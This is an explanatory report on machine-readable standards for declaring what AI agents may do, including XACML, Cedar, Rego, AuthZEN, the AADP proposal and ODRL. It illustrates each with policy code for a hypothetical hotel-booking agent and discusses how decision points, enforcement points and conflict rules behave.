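# Machine-readable standards for declaring what AI agents may and may not do

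## What a permission declaration is and who makes it

A permission declaration is a machine-readable statement of what an AI agent may, must or must not do. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as submitting forms or calling tools, to complete a task for someone. A single task can involve the user's email, a hotel website and a payment service, and the people in charge of each have their own rules for the agent. Although today's models would often read rules in ordinary prose correctly, two agents from different vendors may read the same sentence differently, and a conventional program can't check it at all. An agreed format aims at interoperability, which means that products from different vendors read the same declaration and reach the same result.

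Some of these formats are much older than AI agents. Since 1994 website owners have used robots.txt, a short text file for crawlers (software that fetches web pages in bulk, for uses such as search or AI training). XACML, a language for access rules inside organisations, dates from 2003. Most formats made for agents appeared in 2025 and 2026, and companies that build agents wrote several of them. A common language could make agents from many vendors easier to supervise, or it could mainly give more power to whoever controls the language.

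### What an agent does when it acts

Comet, a web browser from the company Perplexity, contains an agent called the Assistant. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a US appeals court's account of how the agent works. When a user tells the Assistant to find an item on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. It repeats these steps on the next page. Other agents call tools instead of looking at pages. Tools are functions that another program offers them, such as "search rooms" or "send email".

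*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To count as an agent, a system had to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the world through tools it picks itself, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 automated workflows inside businesses.

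The user gives an agent a goal and leaves the steps open, so nobody knows in advance which pages it will visit or can approve each click beforehand. Anyone who wants to limit the agent has to state the limits before it starts, in fairly general terms.

### Four parties with an answer

"May it do this?" is a question for at least four parties.

The first rule-writer is the organisation that runs the agent. For a business agent, this is the employer, which can have several rule-writers of its own. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the business-software standards body OASIS, describes large enterprises in which the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments each manage part of the security policy. For a consumer agent, it is usually the vendor whose servers direct the agent.

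The user gives permission through delegation, a grant of limited authority to the agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) reduces such a grant to what the agent may do, how much and until when. Many real grants leave some of this out. In the blog post *Capability Is Not Permission*, Safahi (2026), a former payments executive, complains that people hand over authority in sentences like "Manage my calendar", leaving the agent to fill in the rest from its training.

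The owner of the site or service that an agent visits can also declare permissions. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a travel site whose owner will let an assistant check seat availability but wants a human to approve any payment. They argue that without a standard way to state this, owners must either block all automated visitors or build a costly login system for them. They propose a site permission file, which a website publishes to tell visiting agents what they may do there.

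A developer who describes an agent or a tool does not grant any permissions by doing so. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard way for agents to call outside tools, lets a tool's developer attach labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". An agent application might use these labels to skip the confirmation box for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But a developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so MCP's rules require client applications to distrust the labels unless they trust the server that supplies the tool.

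One company or person can fill several of these roles. Perplexity developed the Assistant and runs its servers, and someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop is both the organisation and the user.

A user's declaration can also conflict with a site owner's, as in Amazon's case against Perplexity. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. The judges concluded that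 the user had, with the agent as a tool. The ruling doesn't settle which declaration should prevail when a user allows what a site owner forbids, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

The same disagreement is routine outside court. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, browser agents often ignore robots.txt, and their makers justify this by arguing that the agents act on behalf of users. Software that receives several declarations therefore needs a combining rule to settle the outcome when declarations about the same action conflict. Common choices are "any refusal wins" and "any permission wins".

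### A hotel-booking agent

For example, an agent that books hotels might be allowed to search any hotel and read the user's reservations. It may book rooms for up to 300 euros per booking, but only after the user approves each one. It must not message other guests. It may submit at most 10 forms an hour, must keep a log for 90 days, and loses its permission after 30 days.

This is close to what companies are now trying to standardise. The Personal Agent Protocol, a draft from October 2026, covers dealings between consumers' agents and companies. Its website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search rooms, lets an agent see reservations once the user has signed in, and lets it book with the user's approval. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the companies developing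 the protocol. According to the tracker site poppy.md, in *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), users can so far choose only between read-only and write access, so the 300-euro cap would have to be set elsewhere.

The hotel rules contain every part that a declaration can have:

| Part | In the hotel example | Who would normally set it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user's booking agent | User |
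| Which action | Search, read, book; no messages to other guests | User; site owner for the ban on messages |
| On what | Any hotel; the user's own reservations | User |
| Conditions and numerical limits | 300 euros per booking; 10 forms an hour | User for the price; site owner for the forms |
| Whose approval | The user's, before each booking | User |
| Duties | Keep a log for 90 days | Organisation that runs the agent |
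| Until when | 30 days after the grant | User |

A duty, called an obligation in XACML, is something that must be done as a condition of a permission. Formats differ in which of these parts they can include and in the terms used for them. In the file that Marro and colleagues propose, a rule consists of a verb, a selector that picks out elements of a web page, a yes-or-no flag, and optional modifiers such as rate limits and human confirmation. One of their sample rules lets an agent click a site's "post" button up to 10 times an hour.

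Each format also needs a vocabulary, which is an agreed list of the actions, resources and conditions a declaration can name, with their meanings. The vocabulary can make declarations hard to write. The verbs in Marro and colleagues' file, for example, describe actions on a page, such as reading content, clicking an element or submitting a form. "Book a room" would have to become "submit this particular form", and whoever writes the file has to know which form that is.

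Even the plain-word version leaves out details that a program needs, such as whether the 300 euros includes tax and whether the hour is a clock hour or the last 60 minutes. Two bookings at 300 euros for the same trip both pass, because the cap applies to each booking and no rule limits the total. The log rule also has to stay in force after the permission ends. If each entry has to last 90 days, an entry from day 30 must last until day 120, so software that deletes the whole declaration when the permission runs out would also delete the duty to keep the log.

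### Preference, permission, capability and enforcement

People often run four different things together when they talk about what an agent "can" do.

A capability is what the software is technically able to do. Safahi explains it with a payment card, which can pay for anything, while the bank approves one amount at one merchant at one moment. This gap between capability and permission is an old problem. OASIS observed that vendors ship computing platforms with the greatest possible privileges, to suit as many customers as possible, and that most customers then have to restrict them. Similarly, a hotel agent logged in as its user can press a "message this guest" button if the site shows the user one, whether or not the user intended it to.

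A permission is a grant by someone with authority over the matter. An agent can have permission to do something it is unable to do, as when the user has approved a booking but the site's anti-bot test blocks the agent.

A preference is weaker than a permission or a ban. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a draft standard for website owners to state how AI systems may use their content. Under the draft, whoever receives such a statement "has a choice whether to follow" it. The rules in the robots.txt standard, *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), are likewise "not a form of access authorization". Such declarations are preference signals, which the recipient is free to ignore unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

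That last condition means that the wording of a file can't show whether it binds anyone. Marro and colleagues call their file a permission manifest and use "MUST" and "MUST NOT" in it, but they describe it as non-enforceable by design, a tool for signalling and coordination. Without a contract or law behind it, a "MUST NOT" in that file works as a preference signal.

Enforcement is whatever stops the action. Declarations don't provide it, and format developers mostly acknowledge this. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that the working group behind Keller and Thomson's draft does not try to enforce preferences, authenticate crawlers or determine whether anyone complied. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest asking whether any new label is a hint or a contract. If its value depends on its being true, they write, it belongs in the authorisation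 layer, the transport or the runtime. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

### Decision points, enforcement points and defaults

A policy is a set of rules that a program can evaluate to reach a decision such as allow or deny. Where enforcement exists, engineers usually split it into two parts. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision, and the enforcement point carries out that decision by letting the action through or stopping it.

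Suppose that on day 12 the agent finds a room for 280 euros. The enforcement point holds back the booking form and sends the decision point a request that lists the agent, the action, the price, whether the user has approved, how many forms the agent has submitted in the past hour, and the date. All the conditions hold, so the decision point returns "allow" with the duty to log. The enforcement point writes the log entry and releases the form. At 320 euros, or on day 31, the decision point would return "deny" and the enforcement point would not release the form.

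The split lets an organisation change the cap once, in the policy, and have every enforcement point that consults the policy apply the new figure. But the decision point can use only the facts sent to it, so some component has to count the forms. If the agent runs on the user's phone and laptop with separate counters, it can submit 20 forms an hour without either counter exceeding the cap.

Both components can run on either the agent's side or the service's side. In a demonstration library that Marro and colleagues wrote, the software that drives the agent's browser checks the site's file before each click and blocks whatever the file disallows. This works reliably for clicks and forms, but the site owner has to trust the agent's vendor to leave the check switched on. Loosemore would have the service check who sent the agent, what that person allowed, and whether the request stays within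 the service's own limits. These checks protect the service even when somebody has hijacked the agent. The first check is difficult because only ChatGPT Agent, of the 30 agents in the index, signs its requests cryptographically, and an agent that works inside the user's own browser may look exactly like the user.

No list of rules covers everything, so a default has to fill the gaps. The hotel example doesn't mention cancelling a reservation, so the agent may not cancel one under deny by default but may under allow by default, even if the booking is non-refundable. Existing formats handle such gaps differently. Under robots.txt, crawlers may access any page that no rule matches. Keller and Thomson record a missing preference as "unknown" and take no position on what a recipient should then assume. MCP treats a tool without labels as able to modify things, possibly destructive and unsafe to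 repeat, though its maintainers admit that client applications vary in how strictly they apply this.

Allow by default suits the open web, where most site owners have published no rules for agents and treating missing rules as refusals would shut agents out nearly everywhere. Deny by default is safer for an agent that can spend money, and it is the natural reading of the hotel example, where the agent may do only what the rules grant. No rule there grants messaging, so the explicit ban on messaging other guests matters only when the user's declaration is combined with another party's. If the user had merely omitted messaging, the other party's permission could allow it, whereas an explicit ban holds under any combining rule that lets refusals override permissions.

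Most formats are usually used by one kind of declarer, though others could use them too. In the table below, Rego and Cedar are newer languages for the same job as XACML, and ODRL attaches permissions and duties to data. OAuth is the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account. It issues a token with scopes, which are labels for what the token's holder may do. AP2 is Google's payment protocol for agents.

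| Declarer | Usual formats | What the declarer states |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that runs the agent | XACML, Rego, Cedar | What its own agents may do in its systems |
| User | OAuth scopes, AP2, sign-in under the Personal Agent Protocol | What the agent may do in the user's name |
| Owner of a site, service or data | robots.txt and AI preferences; site permission files; ODRL | How crawlers and agents may use pages, functions and data |
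| Developer | MCP tool labels | What a tool does and how risky it is |

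## Writing rules for an organisation's own agents: XACML, Rego and Cedar

An organisation that runs its own agents controls both the decision point and the enforcement points, so it can enforce its rules without anyone else's cooperation. XACML, Cedar and Rego are languages for writing those rules. Suppose a company gives the hotel-booking agent to its staff. The travel department allows bookings of up to 300 euros if the traveller approves, and requires a log to be kept for 90 days. The finance department forbids non-refundable rates.

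### How XACML turns a request into a decision

An XACML request is a set of named facts, called attributes. OASIS sorts them into categories such as subject (who is asking), action, resource (what the action affects) and environment (facts such as the date). For a hotel booking, the request might contain the agent's name, the action "book", the room's price and rate type, and whether the traveller has approved. A request can list several subjects, so the agent and the employee it works for can appear separately. If an attribute is missing, the decision point can get it from a policy information point, which is any system that stores attributes, such as a personnel database.

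The smallest unit is a rule. Its target picks out the requests it applies to, its condition adds a further true-or-false test, and its effect is either Permit or Deny. A policy groups rules, and a policy set groups policies, so travel and finance could each maintain a policy of their own. The travel department's rule looks like this, with shortened identifiers and without data types and some wrapper tags:

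```xml
<Rule RuleId="booking-cap" Effect="Permit">
  <Target>
    <Match MatchId="string-equal">
      <AttributeValue>book</AttributeValue>
      <AttributeDesignator Category="action" AttributeId="action-id"/>
    </Match>
  </Target>
  <Condition>
    <Apply FunctionId="and">
      <Apply FunctionId="double-less-than-or-equal">
        <AttributeDesignator Category="resource" AttributeId="price-eur"/>
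        <AttributeValue>300</AttributeValue>
      </Apply>
      <AttributeDesignator Category="environment" AttributeId="user-approved"/>
    </Apply>
  </Condition>
  <ObligationExpressions>
    <ObligationExpression ObligationId="keep-log-90-days" FulfillOn="Permit"/>
  </ObligationExpressions>
</Rule>
```

If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the target doesn't match or the condition is false, it returns NotApplicable. If the evaluation fails, for example because a required attribute is missing, it returns Indeterminate. A decision point can therefore give four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate.

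An approved room at 280 euros gets Permit, together with the obligation to keep a log. A room at 320 euros gets NotApplicable, because the rule permits bookings up to the cap but does not ban those above it. Whether the second booking goes through depends on the enforcement point. OASIS describes a deny-biased kind, which allows an action only on Permit, and a permit-biased kind, which blocks an action only on Deny and so would never stop a booking because of this cap.

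The enforcement point must refuse access unless it understands and can carry out every obligation that comes with the decision. XACML also has a weaker form of obligation, called advice, which the enforcement point may ignore.

### When two rules conflict

The finance department's rule applies to any booking whose rate type is "non-refundable". It has no condition, and its effect is Deny. If the agent finds an approved, non-refundable room for 280 euros, the travel rule returns Permit and the finance rule returns Deny.

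Every XACML policy names a combining algorithm, which is XACML's term for a combining rule. A single Deny decides the result under deny-overrides, as a single Permit does under permit-overrides. Under first-applicable, the decision point goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies, so the result depends on which department's rule comes first.

| Room (traveller has approved) | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, travel rule first | First-applicable, finance rule first |
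|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 euros, refundable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| 280 euros, non-refundable | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| 320 euros, refundable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
| 280 euros, rate type missing | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |

The last row assumes that the finance rule marks the rate type as a required attribute. When the rate type is missing, the rule returns Indeterminate, and deny-overrides can't return Permit because the failed rule might have returned Deny. If the attribute were optional, a missing rate type would fail to match, and all four columns would show Permit.

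Deny-overrides denies the non-refundable room, as the company wants, but still leaves some requests without a clear yes or no. OASIS also offers deny-unless-permit, which turns every result except Permit into Deny. The company should combine its two rules under deny-overrides in one policy, then put that policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit. Only the room in the first row then gets Permit, and the other three get Deny. If the company applied deny-unless-permit directly to the two rules, a single Permit would be enough to allow the non-refundable room.

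The combining algorithm can also affect which obligations are returned. Under permit-overrides, a decision point may check the rules in any order and stop at the first Permit. If two rules allow the same booking and only one requires a log, two products that both follow the standard can return different obligations. OASIS acknowledges this and provides "ordered" versions of the algorithms that fix the sequence. The standard contains 12 combining algorithms, four of them kept for compatibility with older versions, and users may add their own.

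### Why a portable syntax did not make policies portable

OASIS wanted a common language because large companies were configuring each system separately. That made policy changes expensive and unreliable, and nobody could get an overview of the rules in force. XACML can solve this problem within one company. Moving a policy to another company is much harder, because XACML standardises how to write a rule but leaves most of the vocabulary to each organisation.

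The standard has identifiers for general facts such as the subject's identity, the name of the action and the current time, but not for a room's price or rate type. Suppose the company shares its policy with a partner whose booking system calls the rate type "fare-class". If the finance rule treats the attribute as optional, the rule will never match a request from the partner's system, so the ban won't apply and no error message will appear. Renaming the attribute won't fix differences in meaning, such as a price that excludes tax.

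Obligations have the same problem. Version 3.0 has no standard definitions for them, so the policy writer and the operator of the enforcement point have to agree on what they mean. A partner's enforcement point that doesn't recognise "keep-log-90-days" must refuse every booking, which is safe but makes the policy useless to the partner.

XACML files are also long. OASIS's first example, a rule that lets anyone with an email address at a certain company do anything, takes 39 lines of XML, and the accompanying request takes another 30. The full identifier for the action's name is `urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:action:action-id`. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) notes that ALFA, a shorter notation for XACML policies, makes them easier to read. But someone writing in ALFA still has to invent names for attributes such as the price of a room.

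### Did XACML fail?

In May 2013 the analyst firm Forrester declared XACML largely dead. Forrester's *XACML is dead* (2013) argues that large enterprises had written their own authorisation engines and had not widely adopted the standard. It also argues that XACML suited companies that manage all their users in one central directory, and that companies no longer worked this way. According to The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* (2013), Forrester expected OAuth to take over, and the rival firm Gartner disagreed.

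KuppingerCole's *Another dead body in IT* (2013), from a third analyst firm, defends XACML, arguing that makers of off-the-shelf software can rely on the standard instead of each building their own connectors. Perhaps the most telling verdict is in *Authorization* (2013), a blog post by a supporter who had been on the Credit Suisse team that provided seed funding for Securent, one of the first major XACML products. He didn't think XACML was dead, but he wrote that it had not met his expectations.

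XACML is still maintained. The UN's telecommunications agency published a revised version, ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024), in April 2024. In February 2026 the OASIS committee released a draft, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), that separates XACML's model from XML so that people can write the same policies in other formats such as JSON. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) covers XML, which becomes one option among several. Maintenance is weak evidence of use, however. One known use is Switzerland's electronic patient record, whose technical rules use XACML to decide who may open a document.

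Forrester seems to have been right that XACML would not become the common policy language of large companies. But the newer standards for agents described below still use XACML's model of decision points, enforcement points and obligations.

### The same rules in Cedar and Rego

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar and released it as open source. In Cedar the two departments' rules look like this, with the price in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers:

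```
permit (principal, action == Action::"book", resource)
when { resource.priceCents <= 30000 && context.userApproved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"book", resource)
when { resource.rateType == "non-refundable" };
```

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision point. It derives from Datalog, a language for querying facts, and a Rego policy reads more like a small program:

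```
package hotel

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "book"
  input.price_eur <= 300
  input.user_approved
  not blocked
}

blocked if input.rate_type == "non-refundable"
```

Cedar has one built-in rule for combining policies. It allows a request only if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does, whatever the order of the policies. Rego has no built-in notion of allowing or denying. The policy's author chose the names `allow` and `blocked`, and only the line `not blocked` gives the ban priority. Another author might arrange this differently, which Cutler and colleagues consider a burden on anyone who later reads the policy.

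| | XACML | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission and a ban conflict | The author chooses a combining algorithm | The ban wins | The author programs the priority |
| No rule applies | NotApplicable, unless the author adds a default | Deny | No result, unless the author adds a default |
| A duty such as logging | Obligation | Policies have no place for it | The author can return it as extra data |

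In both versions of the hotel policy, the agent may book the room if the rate type is missing. In Rego, the `blocked` rule doesn't apply because it has no value to compare. In Cedar, the `forbid` policy produces an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar leaves policies with errors out of the decision. This is safe for a policy that grants permission, but skipping a ban can allow an action it was meant to stop. Under deny-overrides, XACML would return Indeterminate here if the author had marked the attribute as required.

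Cedar has a tool that catches most such mistakes in advance. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the attributes of each kind of resource, and the tool rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. The finance department could replace the last line of its policy with `unless { resource has rateType && resource.rateType == "refundable" }`, so that the ban also covers rooms without a rate type.

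Rego can express more than Cedar. Policy writers can use it to search through complex data and define their own ways of weighing evidence, which is useful when an agent's tool call contains, say, a nested list of email recipients. However, Rego's running times are hard to predict. In the worst case they grow exponentially with the size of the input, although Cutler and colleagues expect ordinary access rules to run much faster. Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes, and its restrictions also allow software to prove whether two sets of policies permit the same requests.

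### Speed, governance and use with agents

Cutler and colleagues compared the speed of Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, a language that grants access through relationships such as "owner of the parent folder", but did not include XACML. In each language, they wrote the access rules for three sample applications: a document store, a code-hosting site and a to-do list. For each data point, they generated 200 random datasets and sent 500 requests to each. They timed only the decision, with the data already in memory, and confirmed that the three systems gave the same answers.

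Rego's median time was 43 to 81 times as long as Cedar's, depending on the application, and OpenFGA's was 29 to 35 times as long. In the document store, increasing the number of users, groups, documents and folders from five of each to 50 of each raised Cedar's time from 4 to 5 microseconds and Rego's from 76 to 676.

All the researchers did this work at Amazon, and the tests favoured Cedar's design. Each test application has nested groups or folders, which Cedar handles natively but a Rego policy has to search through. The researchers say that Rego scales far better if the application works out these memberships beforehand, though this moves part of the access logic out of the policy. The difference in speed hardly matters for most agents. Even with 50 users, groups, documents and folders in the document store, Rego decided 99% of requests within about 2 milliseconds, and an AI model usually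 takes far longer to choose its next step. Speed matters more for a gateway that checks calls from thousands of agents.

An OASIS committee governs XACML. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, hosts the other two languages. It has hosted Open Policy Agent, which uses Rego, since 2018, and it accepted Cedar as an early-stage project in October 2025.

Cedar and Rego have both found uses with agents. In December 2025 Amazon previewed a policy feature for AgentCore, its service for running agents, in which a gateway checks each tool call against Cedar policies before the call reaches the tool. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, March 2026) proposes a way to authorise individual operations that a person has delegated to an agent. The policy is written in Rego and sent along with signed evidence of the person's confirmation.

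### AuthZEN: one question for every rule language

A company that changes its rule language may also have to rewrite its enforcement points. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* explains that an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent can't work with an XACML decision point, because each expects requests in its own format. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has standardised the format of requests and responses while leaving the choice of rule language open. The foundation's members approved the specification in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026).

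Under the format that Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, lay down, the hotel agent's enforcement point could ask:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "hotel-booker"},
  "action":   {"name": "book"},
  "resource": {"type": "room", "id": "214",
               "properties": {"price_eur": 280, "rate_type": "refundable"}},
  "context":  {"user_approved": true}
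}
```

The answer is `{"decision": true}` or `{"decision": false}`, so XACML's four results become two. An error in an individual evaluation counts as a refusal. The company could replace an XACML decision point with one that uses Cedar without changing its enforcement points, but it would still have to translate the rules.

Duties are weaker in AuthZEN than in XACML. A decision point can send an obligation with its answer, but Gazitt and colleagues leave the format and meaning to each product. An enforcement point that doesn't understand the obligation "MAY choose to reject the decision", whereas XACML would require it to refuse. An AuthZEN enforcement point could therefore make the booking without keeping the log.

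The vocabulary is also specific to each company. AuthZEN requires every resource to have a type and an identifier, but "room" and "price_eur" are the company's own names. The Dutch government's version, Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, therefore recommends that each implementation document its own terms.

The working group has run into this problem with agents. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, February 2026) proposed COAZ, a way to translate an MCP tool call into an AuthZEN question. In the thread *Updated COAZ proposal* on the group's mailing list, a critic pointed out that a call to a tool named `get_file` could become either the question of whether the user may call the tool with a certain file name as input or the question of whether the user may read that file. A policy that answers the first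 question may not cover the second.

In July the working group published new COAZ drafts. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (2026), by Tulshibagwale and Olivier, two of the group's co-chairs, describes them. The draft for MCP sets a fixed default translation for each MCP method, which a tool's developer can override. In their example, a call to `get_customer` becomes a question about whether Alice may perform that action on customer 12345, with the agent's identity and the case number as context. The defaults give the simplest calls a common form. Two developers who override them can still describe the same operation in different terms, so a company that uses both tools would then need separate rules for each.

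Another draft, from the OpenID Foundation (2026), covers refusals that a person could change. In its example, an agent tries to pay a supplier more than its limit allows. The decision point refuses but indicates that approval is possible, so the agent can record the pending request and come back to it later. Once a manager approves, the decision point evaluates the policy again, and the payment goes through only if the new decision permits it. Until then, under the draft, the refusal has the same effect as any other.

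### Budgets, approvals and a stop switch

XACML, Cedar and Rego policies evaluate one request at a time and don't keep a running total. They can compare this month's spending with a limit if another component supplies the figure, but two requests that arrive together may both use the old figure. Suppose the company's agents have 400 euros left of their 1,000-euro monthly budget. Two 280-euro bookings requested at the same time could both be approved, since each is under the 300-euro cap and the remaining budget, but together they would exceed the budget by 160 euros.

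AADP, Saha's own proposal, is meant for such cases. Like AuthZEN, it leaves the rule language open. The decision point keeps the totals and reserves money when it grants permission. The first booking reserves 280 euros, leaving only 120, so the decision point refuses the second with the reason "budget_exhausted". The enforcement point must report the outcome of each attempt. All enforcement points in an organisation share one logical decision point, so an agent can't get a second allowance by running on a second device.

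Reservations create a new weakness, because a faulty or malicious program could block the budget for everyone else by requesting permissions and never using them. Saha therefore wants each permission that reserves money to have a deadline, after which the decision point releases the money and records the release.

The decision point first checks a stop switch, which overrides every policy. It then checks the fixed limits before asking a person for approval, so nobody has to consider a booking that the rules forbid. Each approval covers one action and expires after a set time. When the agent resumes after approval, the decision point evaluates the request again and refuses it if someone has used the stop switch in the meantime. Irreversible actions always need human approval.

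AADP can't guarantee that an action happens only once. If the connection fails just after the agent submits the booking form, the agent can't determine whether the hotel received it. Under Saha's rules, the enforcement point must report a timeout and may not try again unless it can establish that the first attempt failed. The protocol also can't stop an enforcement point from requesting permission for one action and performing another, or stop an agent from using a tool it can reach without going through an enforcement point.

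The proposal is an individual draft from September 2026, with one reference implementation, onedoor. On one machine, a full cycle of request and report took about half a millisecond. But onedoor doesn't yet follow the draft completely. When a policy limits payment amounts, onedoor refuses amounts written like "40.00", the form used in the draft's own example. Saha added a clarifying sentence to the draft because of this bug and has scheduled a fix.

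## Writing permissions and duties that travel with data: ODRL

XACML, Cedar and Rego work inside a company because the company controls the systems that check the rules. Once the company sends a traveller's data to a hotel chain, its decision point can't monitor what happens to that data. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a format for writing terms that are sent with the data. It began as a language for digital rights management, which controls the copying and use of works such as music and films.

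The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, adopted ODRL 2.2 in February 2018 as two documents. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines the structure of a policy, and *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* defines the terms and how to encode them.

### The parts of a policy

An ODRL policy is a group of rules. Each rule links an action, such as "play" or "delete", to an asset, which can be a file, a service or a physical object. The assigner is the party that issues the rule, and the assignee is the party that receives it. W3C's definition of a party includes any "thing that takes an active role", so an AI agent can be an assignee.

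A rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. It can have constraints, which compare a value with a limit, such as today's date with an end date. A refinement makes the same kind of comparison but narrows the action, for example from "print" to "print at no more than 1,200 dots per inch".

ODRL has three main types of policy. A Set, the default, is any collection of rules. An Offer names an assigner and makes terms public without granting anything. An Agreement names both parties and grants the rights. A hotel could publish one Offer for all agents and then make an Agreement with each customer's agent.

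ODRL's core vocabulary is small, so communities write profiles that add terms for their own field. Software that doesn't recognise a policy's profile must stop processing the policy. This prevents the silent failure that an unfamiliar attribute name can cause in XACML.

### The hotel rules in ODRL

Here is the booking permission and the ban on messages, with web addresses shortened:

```json
{
  "@context": "odrl.jsonld",
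  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "ex:agreement-1",
  "profile": "ex:hotel-profile",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "assigner": "ex:traveller",
  "assignee": "ex:booking-agent",
  "permission": [{
    "target": "ex:hotel-rooms",
    "action": [{
      "rdf:value": {"@id": "ex:book"},
      "refinement": [{
        "leftOperand": "payAmount",
        "operator": "lteq",
        "rightOperand": {"@value": "300.00", "@type": "xsd:decimal"},
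        "unit": "ex:euro"
      }]
    }],
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": {"@value": "2026-12-31", "@type": "xsd:date"}
    }],
    "duty": [
      {"action": {"@id": "ex:getApproval"}},
      {"action": [{
        "rdf:value": {"@id": "ex:keepLog"},
        "refinement": [{
          "leftOperand": "ex:days",
          "operator": "gteq",
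          "rightOperand": {"@value": "90", "@type": "xsd:integer"}
        }]
      }]}
    ]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "ex:other-guests",
    "action": {"@id": "ex:message"}
  }]
}
```

The `@context` line points to a file that defines the ODRL terms for software. The next three lines make this an Agreement, give it an identifier and name its profile. Names that start with `ex:` belong to an imaginary hotel profile, since ODRL has no action for booking a room. The `conflict` line specifies how to resolve clashes between rules. The assigner and assignee are declared outside the individual rules, so they apply to all of them.

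Inside the permission, `target` identifies what the agent may act on and `action` specifies what it may do. The refinement limits bookings to payments of 300 euros or less (`lteq` means "less than or equal to"). The constraint ends the permission on 31 December 2026, 30 days after a grant on 1 December. The two duties are to get the traveller's approval and to keep a log for at least 90 days. The prohibition at the end bans messages to other guests. Searching for rooms and reading reservations would each need another permission.

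Whoever writes the file has to work out the end date by hand. *ODRL Open Issues*, by Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino, lists more than 30 requirements for a future ODRL 3.0, including deadlines that count from an event and recurring time windows. The example leaves out the limit of 10 forms an hour because it would need a recurring time window.

A policy can also specify what happens after a breach. In one of W3C's examples, a person who fails to delete a document as agreed must still delete it and also pay 10 euros to a charity.

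### When a permission and a prohibition conflict

Suppose the finance department's ban on non-refundable rates joins this policy, and the agent finds a non-refundable room for 280 euros. The `conflict` setting decides the outcome:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| `perm` | The permission wins, and the agent may book |
| `prohibit` | The ban wins, and the agent may not book |
| `invalid`, or no setting | The entire policy is void |

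If the default voids the policy, the agent also loses its permission to book refundable rooms, and the ban on messaging guests no longer applies.

ODRL's `conflict` setting is less useful when the rules come from different parties. If a user's policy sets it to `prohibit` and a hotel's sets it to `perm`, the merged policy has both values, and under W3C's rules any conflict then voids the whole policy. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to combine their rules, and ODRL doesn't define a way to do that.

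### Who checks the duties

XACML makes the enforcement point responsible for obligations, but ODRL doesn't assign that job to any component. *Towards Conformance in ODRL 3.0* (Rodríguez-Doncel and Roman, 2025) explains that the charter of the group that wrote version 2.2 excluded access control and enforcement. An ODRL file describes what the parties agreed to, but someone still has to check whether they complied.

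The software for this is called an evaluator. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses. In access control, the evaluator checks whether an action would break the policy before it happens. In monitoring, it looks for violations among actions that have already happened. The paper represents those actions as a table of events, with columns such as time, actor, action and asset, and turns each policy into a database query on the table.

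The result depends on the table being complete, because this approach assumes that any event missing from the table did not happen. An agent that messages another guest without recording it would therefore pass the check, unless the table also includes the hotel's own records.

The 90-day log is a harder problem because W3C describes a permission's duty as a precondition that must be fulfilled before the permitted action. Nobody can finish keeping a log for 90 days before making the booking, so under a literal reading, the policy above never allows a booking.

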